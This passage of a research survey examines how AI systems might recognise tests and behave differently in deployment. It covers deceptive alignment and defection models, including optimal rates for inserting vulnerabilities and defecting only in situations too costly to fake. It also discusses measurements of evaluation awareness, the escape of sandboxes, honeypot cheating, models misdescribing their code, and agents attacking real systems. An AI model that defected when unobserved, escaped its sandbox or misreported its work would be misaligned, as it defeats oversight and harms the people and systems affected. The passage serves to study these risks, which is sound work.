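The best simulator for training may therefore be unsuitable for testing. A policy trained among chequered tables can work well in a real kitchen, but testing it among chequered tables would reveal little if it behaves differently when its images look real. A reconstruction of the kitchen would be a better test environment, provided someone first checks how easily a classifier can tell its images from photographs of the kitchen.

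## Differences that may be impossible to remove

A simulated reconstruction of a kitchen would still differ from the real kitchen even if no classifier could tell its images from photographs. The robot would work in the reconstruction for minutes instead of years, and a knife dropped there would hurt nobody. These differences hardly matter for ordinary robot policies, but they are central to an argument about AI systems that might behave well in training only because bad behaviour would lead the developers to modify them.

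### Deceptive alignment and the end of training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a learned system that searches for actions that serve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers train it on. If the system can predict that training will change its objective if it scores poorly, it serves its current objective best by scoring well for now. They call this deceptive alignment, and they call the system's later switch to pursuing its own objective defection.

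The system does not have to be conscious or understand anything in a human sense. As Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, point out, it only has to behave as if it reasoned strategically. Hubinger and colleagues do require three other things:

1. The system has an objective that extends beyond the next update to its parameters.
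2. It can model the fact that training selects for some objective, and it has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

Without the first or second condition, the system has no reason to give up anything now for the sake of later episodes, and without the third, it gains nothing by waiting.

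Their example is a robot on a grid. The developers train it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Two training episodes are followed by three deployment episodes. If the robot goes to B during training, the training algorithm permanently changes its objective to A. The robot knows all of this.

| Plan | Training 1 | Training 2 | Deployment 1 | Deployment 2 | Deployment 3 | Visits to B |
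|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| Wait one episode | A | B | A | A | A | 1 |
| Wait until training ends | A | A | B | B | B | 3 |

Waiting is the best plan, and during training it looks exactly like the behaviour of a robot whose objective really is A.

The plan depends on the robot knowing when training has ended. In the example it can count episodes, but a real system would need some other sign. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a deceptively aligned system to look for distributional shift, and they list the move from simulation to the real world first among the differences it might detect. They think this move would probably cause more detectable shift than developers could hide.

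Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, apply the argument to models pretrained on large datasets and then fine-tuned with human feedback. They explain why a very small shift could change behaviour completely. An ordinary policy responds roughly in proportion to the change, pushing slightly harder when the table is slightly rougher. A deceptively aligned system would respond to what the change implied about its chances of achieving its goals, and a tiny cue could imply a large difference in those chances. Ngo and colleagues also advise caution in reasoning about phenomena that nobody has yet cleanly observed or formalised.

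The puck-pushing policy of Peng and colleagues almost certainly meets none of the three conditions. Its reward covers only one short episode, and none of its inputs describes its training. The co-trained policies of Wei and colleagues carry information about their domain, but this has the ordinary use of helping them choose the right push, so finding such information in a policy is not evidence of deceptive alignment.

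### What better simulators leave in place

Removing every detectable difference between training and deployment would be one way to contain a deceptively aligned system. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this is feasible, for reasons largely unrelated to rendering or friction.

People usually deploy a system to solve new problems. If deployment were limited to problems that could have come up in training, a factory robot could never handle a new product. Domain randomisation helps, since a new product may still fall within a wide training range, but it can't cover problems that the developers did not foresee.

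Running time also differs, since a robot trained in episodes that last seconds may run for years once installed. Developers can hide this by clearing the system's memory at short intervals, which works for pushing pucks but not for a job that takes a month. A system that keeps its memories will eventually have more of them than it had in training, and perhaps some of a kind that forms only after a long run. Weak cues can also add up over a long record, as they did in the timing example. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) raises the same worry about tests of AI systems.

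A simulator can contain only what its builders can compute. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a result that is too hard to compute during training but that someone will probably have computed by the time the system is in use. More computing power raises this limit but doesn't remove it. The limit matters only if the system encounters something beyond it in its work, which is unlikely for a robot that stacks plates.

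If some of a policy's internal state carries over from one step to the next, the policy might also detect that training is changing its parameters, and later that the changes have stopped. A policy that keeps learning after deployment would not have this cue, but it would still meet real opportunities to cause harm, another difference on Hubinger and colleagues' list.

None of this shows that a given system would detect these differences or act on them. Hubinger and colleagues limit their claim about very subtle shifts to a "sufficiently advanced" system.

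### Safe tests and consequential deployments

A test of an untrusted system has to limit the harm the system can do, but a useful deployment has to let it affect the world, which gives it at least some ability to cause harm. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* treats this difference as a basic obstacle to realistic testing. A more accurate simulator does not remove the difference, because a test in which the system could do as much damage as in deployment would no longer be safe.

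Suppose a kitchen robot chops vegetables beside a person. A tester who doubts that the robot is safe will replace the person with a dummy, so that a mistake doesn't injure anyone. The policy can use this difference to recognize deployment only if the precaution changes what it observes, and with a lifelike enough dummy, it may not.

Whether a stand-in is good enough depends on the task. A dummy may be an adequate substitute for a person if the robot sees only a blurred outline of whoever is nearby. For a software agent that acts on other computers, the test environment has to produce plausible responses to actions it doesn't really carry out, and this becomes harder the longer and more freely the agent can act.

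The difference also makes it hard to measure how well a system recognises deployment. Developers cannot measure this directly in an untrusted system without deploying it, and any safe substitute for deployment is another test.

*Bounding eval awareness* proposes a way around this for systems of roughly human-expert ability. Trusted experts, with help from AI tools, work both in a test environment and in a setting where their actions have real effects, then try to tell the two apart. The paper also proposes training a classifier to do this from records of their work. If neither the experts nor the classifier can distinguish the settings, a system no more capable than they are probably can't either.

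This proposal is a reasonable reply to the claim that any difference will reveal a test. It repeats the domain-classifier test, with people collecting the data. The proposal acknowledges that its classifier only receives data on what the experts chose to examine, whereas a language model may pick up patterns in text that people miss and use them to decide what to examine next.

A comment on the proposal points out that rare cases are a further problem. If experts recognised none of 3,000 sampled deployment situations, the true share of recognisable ones could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that handled a million requests a day would receive 1,000 recognisable ones.

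### What a convincing test would cost

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* argues that a system could judge whether it is being tested, without finding any flaw in the test, by estimating what its situation would cost to fake and whether an evaluator would plausibly pay that much. Anyone can write a question about an imaginary dilemma in a minute, so such a question may well be a test. A long project with years of consistent records and many people involved would be extremely expensive to stage, so it is probably real. A misaligned system could therefore behave as intended by default and defect only in situations too expensive to be tests.

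The argument assumes a system that is capable, strategic, misaligned and well informed about how its developers test and deploy it, without implying that such systems are likely. It also depends on a conjecture that the highest-stakes situations take the most resources to fake, because important tasks need a lot of real information. This is plausible, but nobody has a theory of how the resources needed for a convincing test grow with the complexity of the task.

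The argument applies even if the system cannot tell a staged project from a real one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that evaluators staged a certain kind of project before releasing the system. A plan to defect only in projects of that kind would still escape testing 98% of the time, because evaluators can seldom run such a test.

Evaluators can respond by secretly choosing at random which kinds of high-stakes project to stage. If there are ten kinds and they can afford to stage three, they would have a 30% chance of catching a plan aimed at any given kind. *Bounding eval awareness* similarly argues that tests needn't cover every kind of deployment if the system cannot know which kinds they cover. A 30% risk would not deter a system with nothing to lose, but the tests would sometimes expose such a system.

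Realistic tests are also much easier for some evaluators to create than for others. A company that already uses a system in its own research has real records and tasks to test it on. *If This Were a Test* describes such tests as the most promising countermeasure, although evaluators must still keep them from having real consequences, which could require elaborate staging for complex work. AI may make that staging easier too. Kovařík and colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI's ability to create realistic tests will improve faster than its ability to recognize them.

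Another option is to give the system less information. Doing this only in tests is useless, because the system could then recognize deployment by the extra information. Developers would have to limit the information in deployment too, for example by lowering a real camera's resolution to match the simulated one. This makes the test more convincing but the robot worse at its job. The approach suits a robot that can stack plates from blurry images, but not a system whose task depends on detailed records.

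### Defecting without being able to tell

Hiding every difference would not remove the incentive to defect. Suppose the robot on the grid can't tell which episode it is in. Hubinger and colleagues compare its position to that of an absent-minded driver who cannot remember which of two identical exits he has reached. The robot can still choose a probability $p$ of going to B in each episode. If it first does so during training, it visits B once in total. If it gets through both training episodes, it can expect $3p$ visits in deployment. Its expected number of visits is

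$$V(p)=p+(1-p)p+3p(1-p)^2.$$

This is highest at $p=5/9$, or about 0.56. (Hubinger and colleagues give about 0.61, but their stated rules lead to 5/9, and $V$ is 1.13 at either value.) So the robot does best by gambling, but it gains little over going to B at once, which would yield 1 visit. A robot that knew when training ended would make 3. The gambling robot also gives itself away during training 80% of the time.

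Kovařík and colleagues analyse a larger case. A company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if it has passed every test. For each task, a misaligned assistant can write secure code or insert a vulnerability, and it cannot distinguish tests from real use or remember earlier tasks. Inserting a vulnerability in real use is worth 1 to it, writing secure code there is worth $u$, and not being in use is worth 0. It chooses $p$ to maximise

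$$(1-p)^{1000}\,\big[p+(1-p)u\big]\times 10{,}000.$$

If $u=0$, the best $p$ is 1/1001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing the tests. If it passes, it inserts about ten vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, so the tests limit the damage even when they don't catch it.

*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* considers a lower rate of misbehaviour, 1 in 10,000. A system that misbehaved this rarely would pass 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, yet with millions of interactions a day it would misbehave hundreds of times daily. Monitoring would soon expose this if the monitors could recognise the misbehaviour. A system might also find it hard to keep to such a low rate without visibly reasoning about it. The paper accepts this difficulty but gives it little weight, because there may be ways around it that people haven't thought of.

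The best $p$ also depends heavily on what the assistant has to lose. It is zero if $u$ is greater than 1/1001, so an assistant that gains even slightly more than a thousandth as much from writing secure code as from inserting a vulnerability would never risk failing a test.

A small amount of certainty about deployment has the same effect on test results. Suppose $u$ is 0 again, nothing marks the tests, and a share $q$ of real tasks could not possibly be tests. The assistant can insert vulnerabilities in those tasks at no risk, so the bracket becomes $q+(1-q)p$. This equals $p+(1-p)q$, the earlier expression with $q$ in place of $u$. If the assistant can recognise more than one real task in 1,001, it does best by behaving perfectly on all other tasks.

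With $q=1\%$, it would pass every test and then insert about 100 vulnerabilities. An assistant with $u=1\%$ and no recognisable tasks would also pass every test but insert none. More tests would not distinguish them. Kovařík and colleagues conclude the same from a more general model. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* argues that behaviour alone cannot, in general, distinguish an aligned system from one that complies only under certain conditions.

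Real evidence is rarely so conclusive, which gives testers some advantage. If the assistant mistook one test in 1,000 for a recognisable real task, 1,000 tests would have a 63% chance of catching it. To have a 95% chance of passing all 1,000, it could make that mistake in no more than about one test in 20,000. Varied tests are therefore useful even if most are unconvincing, because a few may fool the assistant. Models can also make the opposite error, as some did in 2026 when they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

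### Systems without hidden goals

All three arguments weaken if the system has no stable goals, but such a system could still behave inconsistently. *Bounding eval awareness* notes that a language model might work more like a simulator of characters, in which case it could produce a misaligned character in deployment without any warning in training. The model would not have been waiting for an opportunity, so trying to catch it with a tempting one might fail.

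Selection can also make a system behave differently when it is tested, even if the system has no goal or plan. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast replication, so they checked replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

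The organisms, however, evolved under selection both during the checks and outside them, and replicating quickly outside the checks directly increased their numbers. A policy trained only in simulation is never rewarded for what it does in reality, so selection alone cannot teach it to defect there. It would have to infer from other knowledge that deployment exists and that its actions there would have different consequences. This makes the argument of Hubinger and colleagues more plausible for a language model that has read about AI training than for a policy that controls a robot arm from joint angles.

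*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, reports that language models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently, but they could do so without a long-term plan. For models without such a plan, more realistic tests should give better predictions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI tried this on four releases in its GPT-5 series, and for one, GPT-5.4, it made its predictions without knowing the outcome. The simulations gave informative estimates of how often the models misbehaved after release, and did better than baselines built from adversarially selected production data. Their estimates of how often the models identified the setting as an evaluation were also much closer to those from real traffic than the estimates from traditional tests were.

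These results are good evidence that realism improves estimates of ordinary misbehaviour. They are much weaker evidence about a system that defects only when it meets a rare and unmistakable opportunity, because the system's estimated rate of misbehaviour would be zero in a simulation that never contains that opportunity.

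## Language-model agents trained and tested in simulated environments

OpenAI based its forecasts on real conversations, but developers often build the environments for training and testing language-model agents from scratch. Such an agent is a language model that repeatedly reads text, writes a message or a command, and reads the result. Its policy maps the text so far to the next message or command. Training or testing it requires something that responds to its messages and commands, but using real customers, accounts and servers is slow and can expose private data or cause damage.

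### Stand-ins for users, tools and computers

Suppose a developer wants an agent to handle refunds for an online shop. A second language model is told to play a customer whose shoes don't fit and who has lost the receipt. A program or another language model returns the results of the agent's tool calls, such as the order record. A saved copy of the shop's website replaces the live one, and the agent's commands run in a container, which behaves like a separate computer. A grader then scores the outcome, for example by checking the database for the refund. In training, the agent attempts many such cases, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

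Each stand-in can go wrong in ways that match the robot's problems. The flaws below are invented examples.

| Stand-in | Possible flaw | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer | Writes complete, tidy messages and never sends a blurred photograph of a label | Observation |
| Simulated customer | Calmly accepts a refusal that would make a real customer threaten to call the bank | Dynamics |
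| Simulated tool | Returns an order that arrived before the customer placed it | Observation |
| Simulated tool | Confirms a change of address, then returns the old address on the next call | Dynamics |
| Copied website | Stock never runs out, whatever the agent orders | Dynamics |
| Container | Holds no old files and no trace of other users | Observation |
| Choice of cases | Half the requests tempt the agent to break a rule | Task |
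| Grader | Counts a refund as a success even if the agent lied to the customer about the delay | Objective |

According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has found that its stronger models more easily notice flaws in simulated environments, including inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A simulator that passed a realism check with one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so it needs a new check for each new model.

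Language models can also draw on descriptions of tests in their training text. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when the testing organisation Apollo evaluated Meta's model Muse Spark, the model named Apollo and another tester, METR, in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". A honeypot is a test that tempts a model to misbehave.

*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing information about specific training environments, tests and oversight methods from the training text of potentially dangerous models. This seems sensible for details that a model doesn't need for its work. Cam says the case for this proposal still relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and that experiments are under way.

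Filtering might not be enough, because training in simulated environments could itself teach a model to recognize them. A co-trained robot benefits from identifying its domain when the right action differs between domains. Similarly, a language model trained under many graders benefits from working out what each one measures. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports an experiment in which researchers removed every training example that mentioned being evaluated. The model still began to mention being evaluated more often during the short training run that followed. This result is consistent with the incentive to identify graders, but doesn't establish that the incentive caused it.

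### Four ways to measure recognition

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Chance is 0.5 on this measure. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents than on chats.

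Models from 2025 therefore did much better than chance but worse than people. OpenAI's later experiment in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found a starker separation. A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 labelled each of GPT-5.2's transcripts as a test or real use. Other monitors read the model's written reasoning. One looked for explicit statements that it was being tested, and another looked for metagaming, or reasoning about the graders or the oversight process. The table gives the share of transcripts that each method flagged.

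| Transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Stated awareness of a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

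The first column overstates how well GPT-5.2 can detect testing itself, because the tests and the conversations also differ in content. The detector relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. A domain classifier for robots similarly confuses content with domain when one dataset contains more pushes than the other.

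Matched transcripts reduce that problem. The tester takes a real task, builds a test version with the same request and similar files, and checks whether the detector can still tell the two transcripts apart. The match is never complete, and a detector that fails on one set of pairs may succeed on others.

As with the novelty detector, most alarms would be false if tests were rare. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, only 1.8% of the flagged conversations would be tests, even if the detector caught every test.

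Asking a model whether it is being tested also doesn't establish that it was thinking about tests before the question. Reading its reasoning for unprompted statements avoids this problem but misses recognition that the model doesn't write down. In the reward-hacking tests, the detector labelled every transcript a test, but the model stated in only 1.2% of them that it was being tested. It reasoned about graders or oversight in three quarters of the transcripts, so a monitor that looked only for explicit statements about being tested would have missed most of the relevant reasoning.

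*eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a self-published analysis of 32,000 responses from six models, found a similar weakness. Test-like wording in the prompt was a better predictor of changes in refusal rates than the models' stated awareness of being tested. Its author describes the results as correlational.

Measurements of a model's internals can show that it recognises a test even when its text never mentions this. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* uses linear probes to find activations related to test awareness. These probes need the same controls as the robot probes, because a probe that has learned to recognise exam questions would also score well without detecting any belief about being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, internal readings of Anthropic's model Mythos showed that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour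 without mentioning either in its reasoning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic now bases some tests on real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure. The company also keeps safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

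### Replaying real conversations

Unlike replaying a robot's commands, which removes the policy from control, OpenAI's method replays the start of a real conversation and has the policy continue it. The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a random user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A language-model grader checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that showed a given kind was the forecast of its rate after release.

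Replay largely avoids the need for a simulated user, because a real person wrote every user message the model reads. However, the user can't react to the new reply. If a model would mislead someone and then admit it when challenged, the replay includes only the misleading reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. That is mildly reassuring for rates of misbehaviour in chat, but it is little evidence about agents whose work depends on a long negotiation with a user.

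The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations. They froze the main forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at its real misbehaviour rates. Four of the 20 categories show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
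| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. It also predicted that calculator hacking would become rarer, but calculator hacking tripled. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

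The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. For disallowed content, the simpler method used a set of difficult prompts that had previously made models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7.

The other baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, was harder to beat. Replay had the lower error in 11 of 20 categories, and the preregistered test gave no evidence that replay was better overall ($p=0.66$). Replay did better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the lower error in 8 of them. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change that much, but can treat a large predicted change as a reason to look more closely.

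To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for its misbehaviour rate on replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for its rate on replays of its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its real rate. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of using an older model's conversations, and the second is the effect of the replay software and its tools. The two can cancel out, as false successes and false failures did for the robots. For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the second factor. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software in the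 live product, and says it has since fixed that difference.

Models rarely took the replays for tests, as the first two rows of the recognition table show. Stated awareness of testing was rarer in replay than in real use. The percentages correspond to about 21 replayed conversations and 54 real ones, out of roughly 300,000 each, a difference too large to be chance if the conversations are independent. The replay was therefore an imperfect copy, though this difference is tiny and in the less worrying direction. Similar detector results for replayed and real conversations don't rule out other differences, because the detector wasn't trained to tell the two apart.

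The method also misses failures that don't appear in its sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Because researchers outside OpenAI can't access its records, the company also tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

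### Why tool outputs are hard to simulate

In a chat, most of the information a model needs to reply is in the conversation. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies, and each result depends on files, servers and accounts outside the text. It is often impossible to recreate all of these as they were during an earlier session, and an untested model can't safely act on the live ones.

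OpenAI therefore had another language model write the tool results. If the agent deletes a file and lists the folder 50 commands later, the simulator has to leave that file out and produce plausible sizes and dates for files it has no data on. If each result had a 1% chance of containing a noticeable mistake, an agent that made 200 calls would have an 87% chance of encountering at least one.

The researchers gave the simulator four kinds of help:

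- the original session, so that identical commands could return identical results and earlier network failures could recur
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands for real
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

They tested the result on sessions in which employees used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 read the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

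A result near chance may reflect a weak classifier, and there is some reason to suspect that here. GPT-5.4 had produced the real endings and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, so a good enough classifier could have told them apart by the agents' habits, even if the simulated tool results were perfect. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, which are presumably easier to reconstruct than, say, an agent's dealings with a live payment system. The improvement from 11.6% to 49.5% is still large, and it shows that much of the earlier unrealism came from missing information that a developer can supply.

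### When recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance. Let $q_t$ and $q_d$ be the shares of test and deployment episodes that a model takes for tests. Let $m_1$ be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and $m_0$ its rate when it doesn't. If the two settings are otherwise the same, the difference between the test result and real behaviour is

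$$m_{\text{test}}-m_{\text{deployment}}=(q_t-q_d)(m_1-m_0).$$

Measurements of recognition estimate the first bracket. Estimating the second requires changing what the model thinks without changing its task, as with the edited images for robots.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* steers models towards or away from test awareness by changing their activations directly. In an experiment described in Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Ray, Srivastava and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They gave ten models everyday dilemmas with a rule to set aside a value such as sympathy. Models followed the rule more often when the prompt indicated that someone might monitor their answers. Averaged over 32 values, the difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. None of the ten was among the leading models of 2026,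 so the range mainly shows how much models can vary.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in testing, both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

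Anthropic also looked for cases where the model recognized a test without saying so. According to cheema, who cites the system card (Anthropic's published account of its tests), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

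These figures apply to audit scenarios, not to ordinary use, and they depend on a judge's reading of the internal evidence. They also don't show the direction of the effect. A model that suspects a test and double-checks its work would count the same as one that hides a shortcut. cheema criticises the card for offering little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism seems fair, because without that estimate a reader can't tell whether the other safety results are too optimistic, too pessimistic or about right.

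Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. Greater suspicion of being tested might explain part of that fall. But Opus 5.5 did so in only 3.3% of scenarios, with almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1. Something other than the awareness measured in the audits must therefore account for much of the difference between models.

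*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that tested the effect more directly. In a honeypot where Claude models sometimes cheat, one sentence was added at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts without the sentence and in 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

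If the sentence determined whether Fable 5.2 thought it was being tested, we can use $m_1=7\%$ and $m_0=34\%$ in the formula. A model that recognised 80% of tests and mistook 10% of real tasks for tests would then cheat in roughly 12% of tests and 31% of real tasks. The assumption is doubtful because the model may have suspected a test in some of the attempts without the sentence, in which case 34% is too low an estimate of $m_0$.

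peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. Running the models is expensive, so peralice tried only the change that had seemed most telling in earlier work, and describes the added sentence as very obvious but also very unlike the model's usual input. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid". peralice later changed it, no longer sure that this was true, and directed readers to a comment by Tim Hua.

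The sentence reveals the test, but it also states that the benchmark measures the model's behaviour, which may prompt the model to behave well. A second control sentence, stating for example that the benchmark measures speed, would help separate the two effects.

Other results in the post are consistent with the model recognizing honeypots, but don't prove that it does. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the honeypots on peralice's benchmark. Its overall average was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had exploitable flaws. In some of the honeypot attempts, peralice at first thought the grader had flagged cheating by mistake, because the model had misdescribed its own code, which is a reason not to rely on what a model says about its work.

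### Guessing the wrong purpose

Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is in use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test of coding agents and in similar situations from real Codex sessions. Infobae reports that all six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models' success seems to have depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in text that an agent reads. A warning in a file or a tool result can look much like an injected instruction, so a model that ignores the warning may be trying to pass a prompt-injection test.

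This comparison is correlational, and the cases that models guessed correctly may also have had clearer warnings. Hsu and Arnesen say they could match tests to real sessions only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. Still, the result is evidence against correcting test scores on the assumption that recognizing a test always makes a model look better than it is.

The models also sometimes mistook real sessions for tests. They reasoned that they were being evaluated in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions, where their commands were changing somebody's code, compared with 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model.

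## When models took the real internet for a simulation

A coding agent that mistakes real work for a test may damage somebody's files. During a hacking exercise, the same mistake may lead an agent to attack strangers' systems, as Claude models did in seven test runs that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Irregular, an outside company, built all the exercises. Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that block hacking in its released models,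 which is standard practice for measuring what a model can do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents from a review of 141,006 runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the review had missed. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it described its surroundings | How the run ended |
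|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | A simulated internet | Time ran out |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Copied a real company's user data and, in the most aggressive run, altered records | A real company that was part of the exercise | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | A sealed copy of the internet, then a real company | The model stopped |
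| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | Machines belonging to the exercise | It used up its token budget |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real and reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. The date was poor evidence, because a model's training data ends before its deployment, so it should expect to see a later date in real use.

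The internal model spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) investigating whether its surroundings were real, and wrongly concluded that they were a replica. About 600 actions later, it recognised a real company and stopped. Opus 4.7 called its target real, but assumed it was in scope because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but another configuration error made the command fail. It tried to end the exercise seven more times during the run.

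### Why Anthropic withdrew its July account

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). According to their prompt, the models were offline, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic also argued that a target's realism is not clear evidence that it is real, because hacking exercises often include realistic details.

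Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this account in September. The company now thinks its claims about what the models believed were too strong, because they were based only on what the models wrote. A model may call its surroundings simulated because it has weighed the evidence, or because it is already set on continuing and produces a reason to do so.

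Both explanations predict much the same transcript, but they predict different behavior when the model gets different evidence about whether its target is real. A model that attacks only because it thinks its target is a simulation should stop when it has good reason to think the target is real. To distinguish the explanations, Anthropic questioned copies of the models, reran parts of the transcripts with changes, and examined the models' internal activations. It did this for the three incidents it had disclosed in July, and has examined the fourth less closely.

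### Questioning copies of the model

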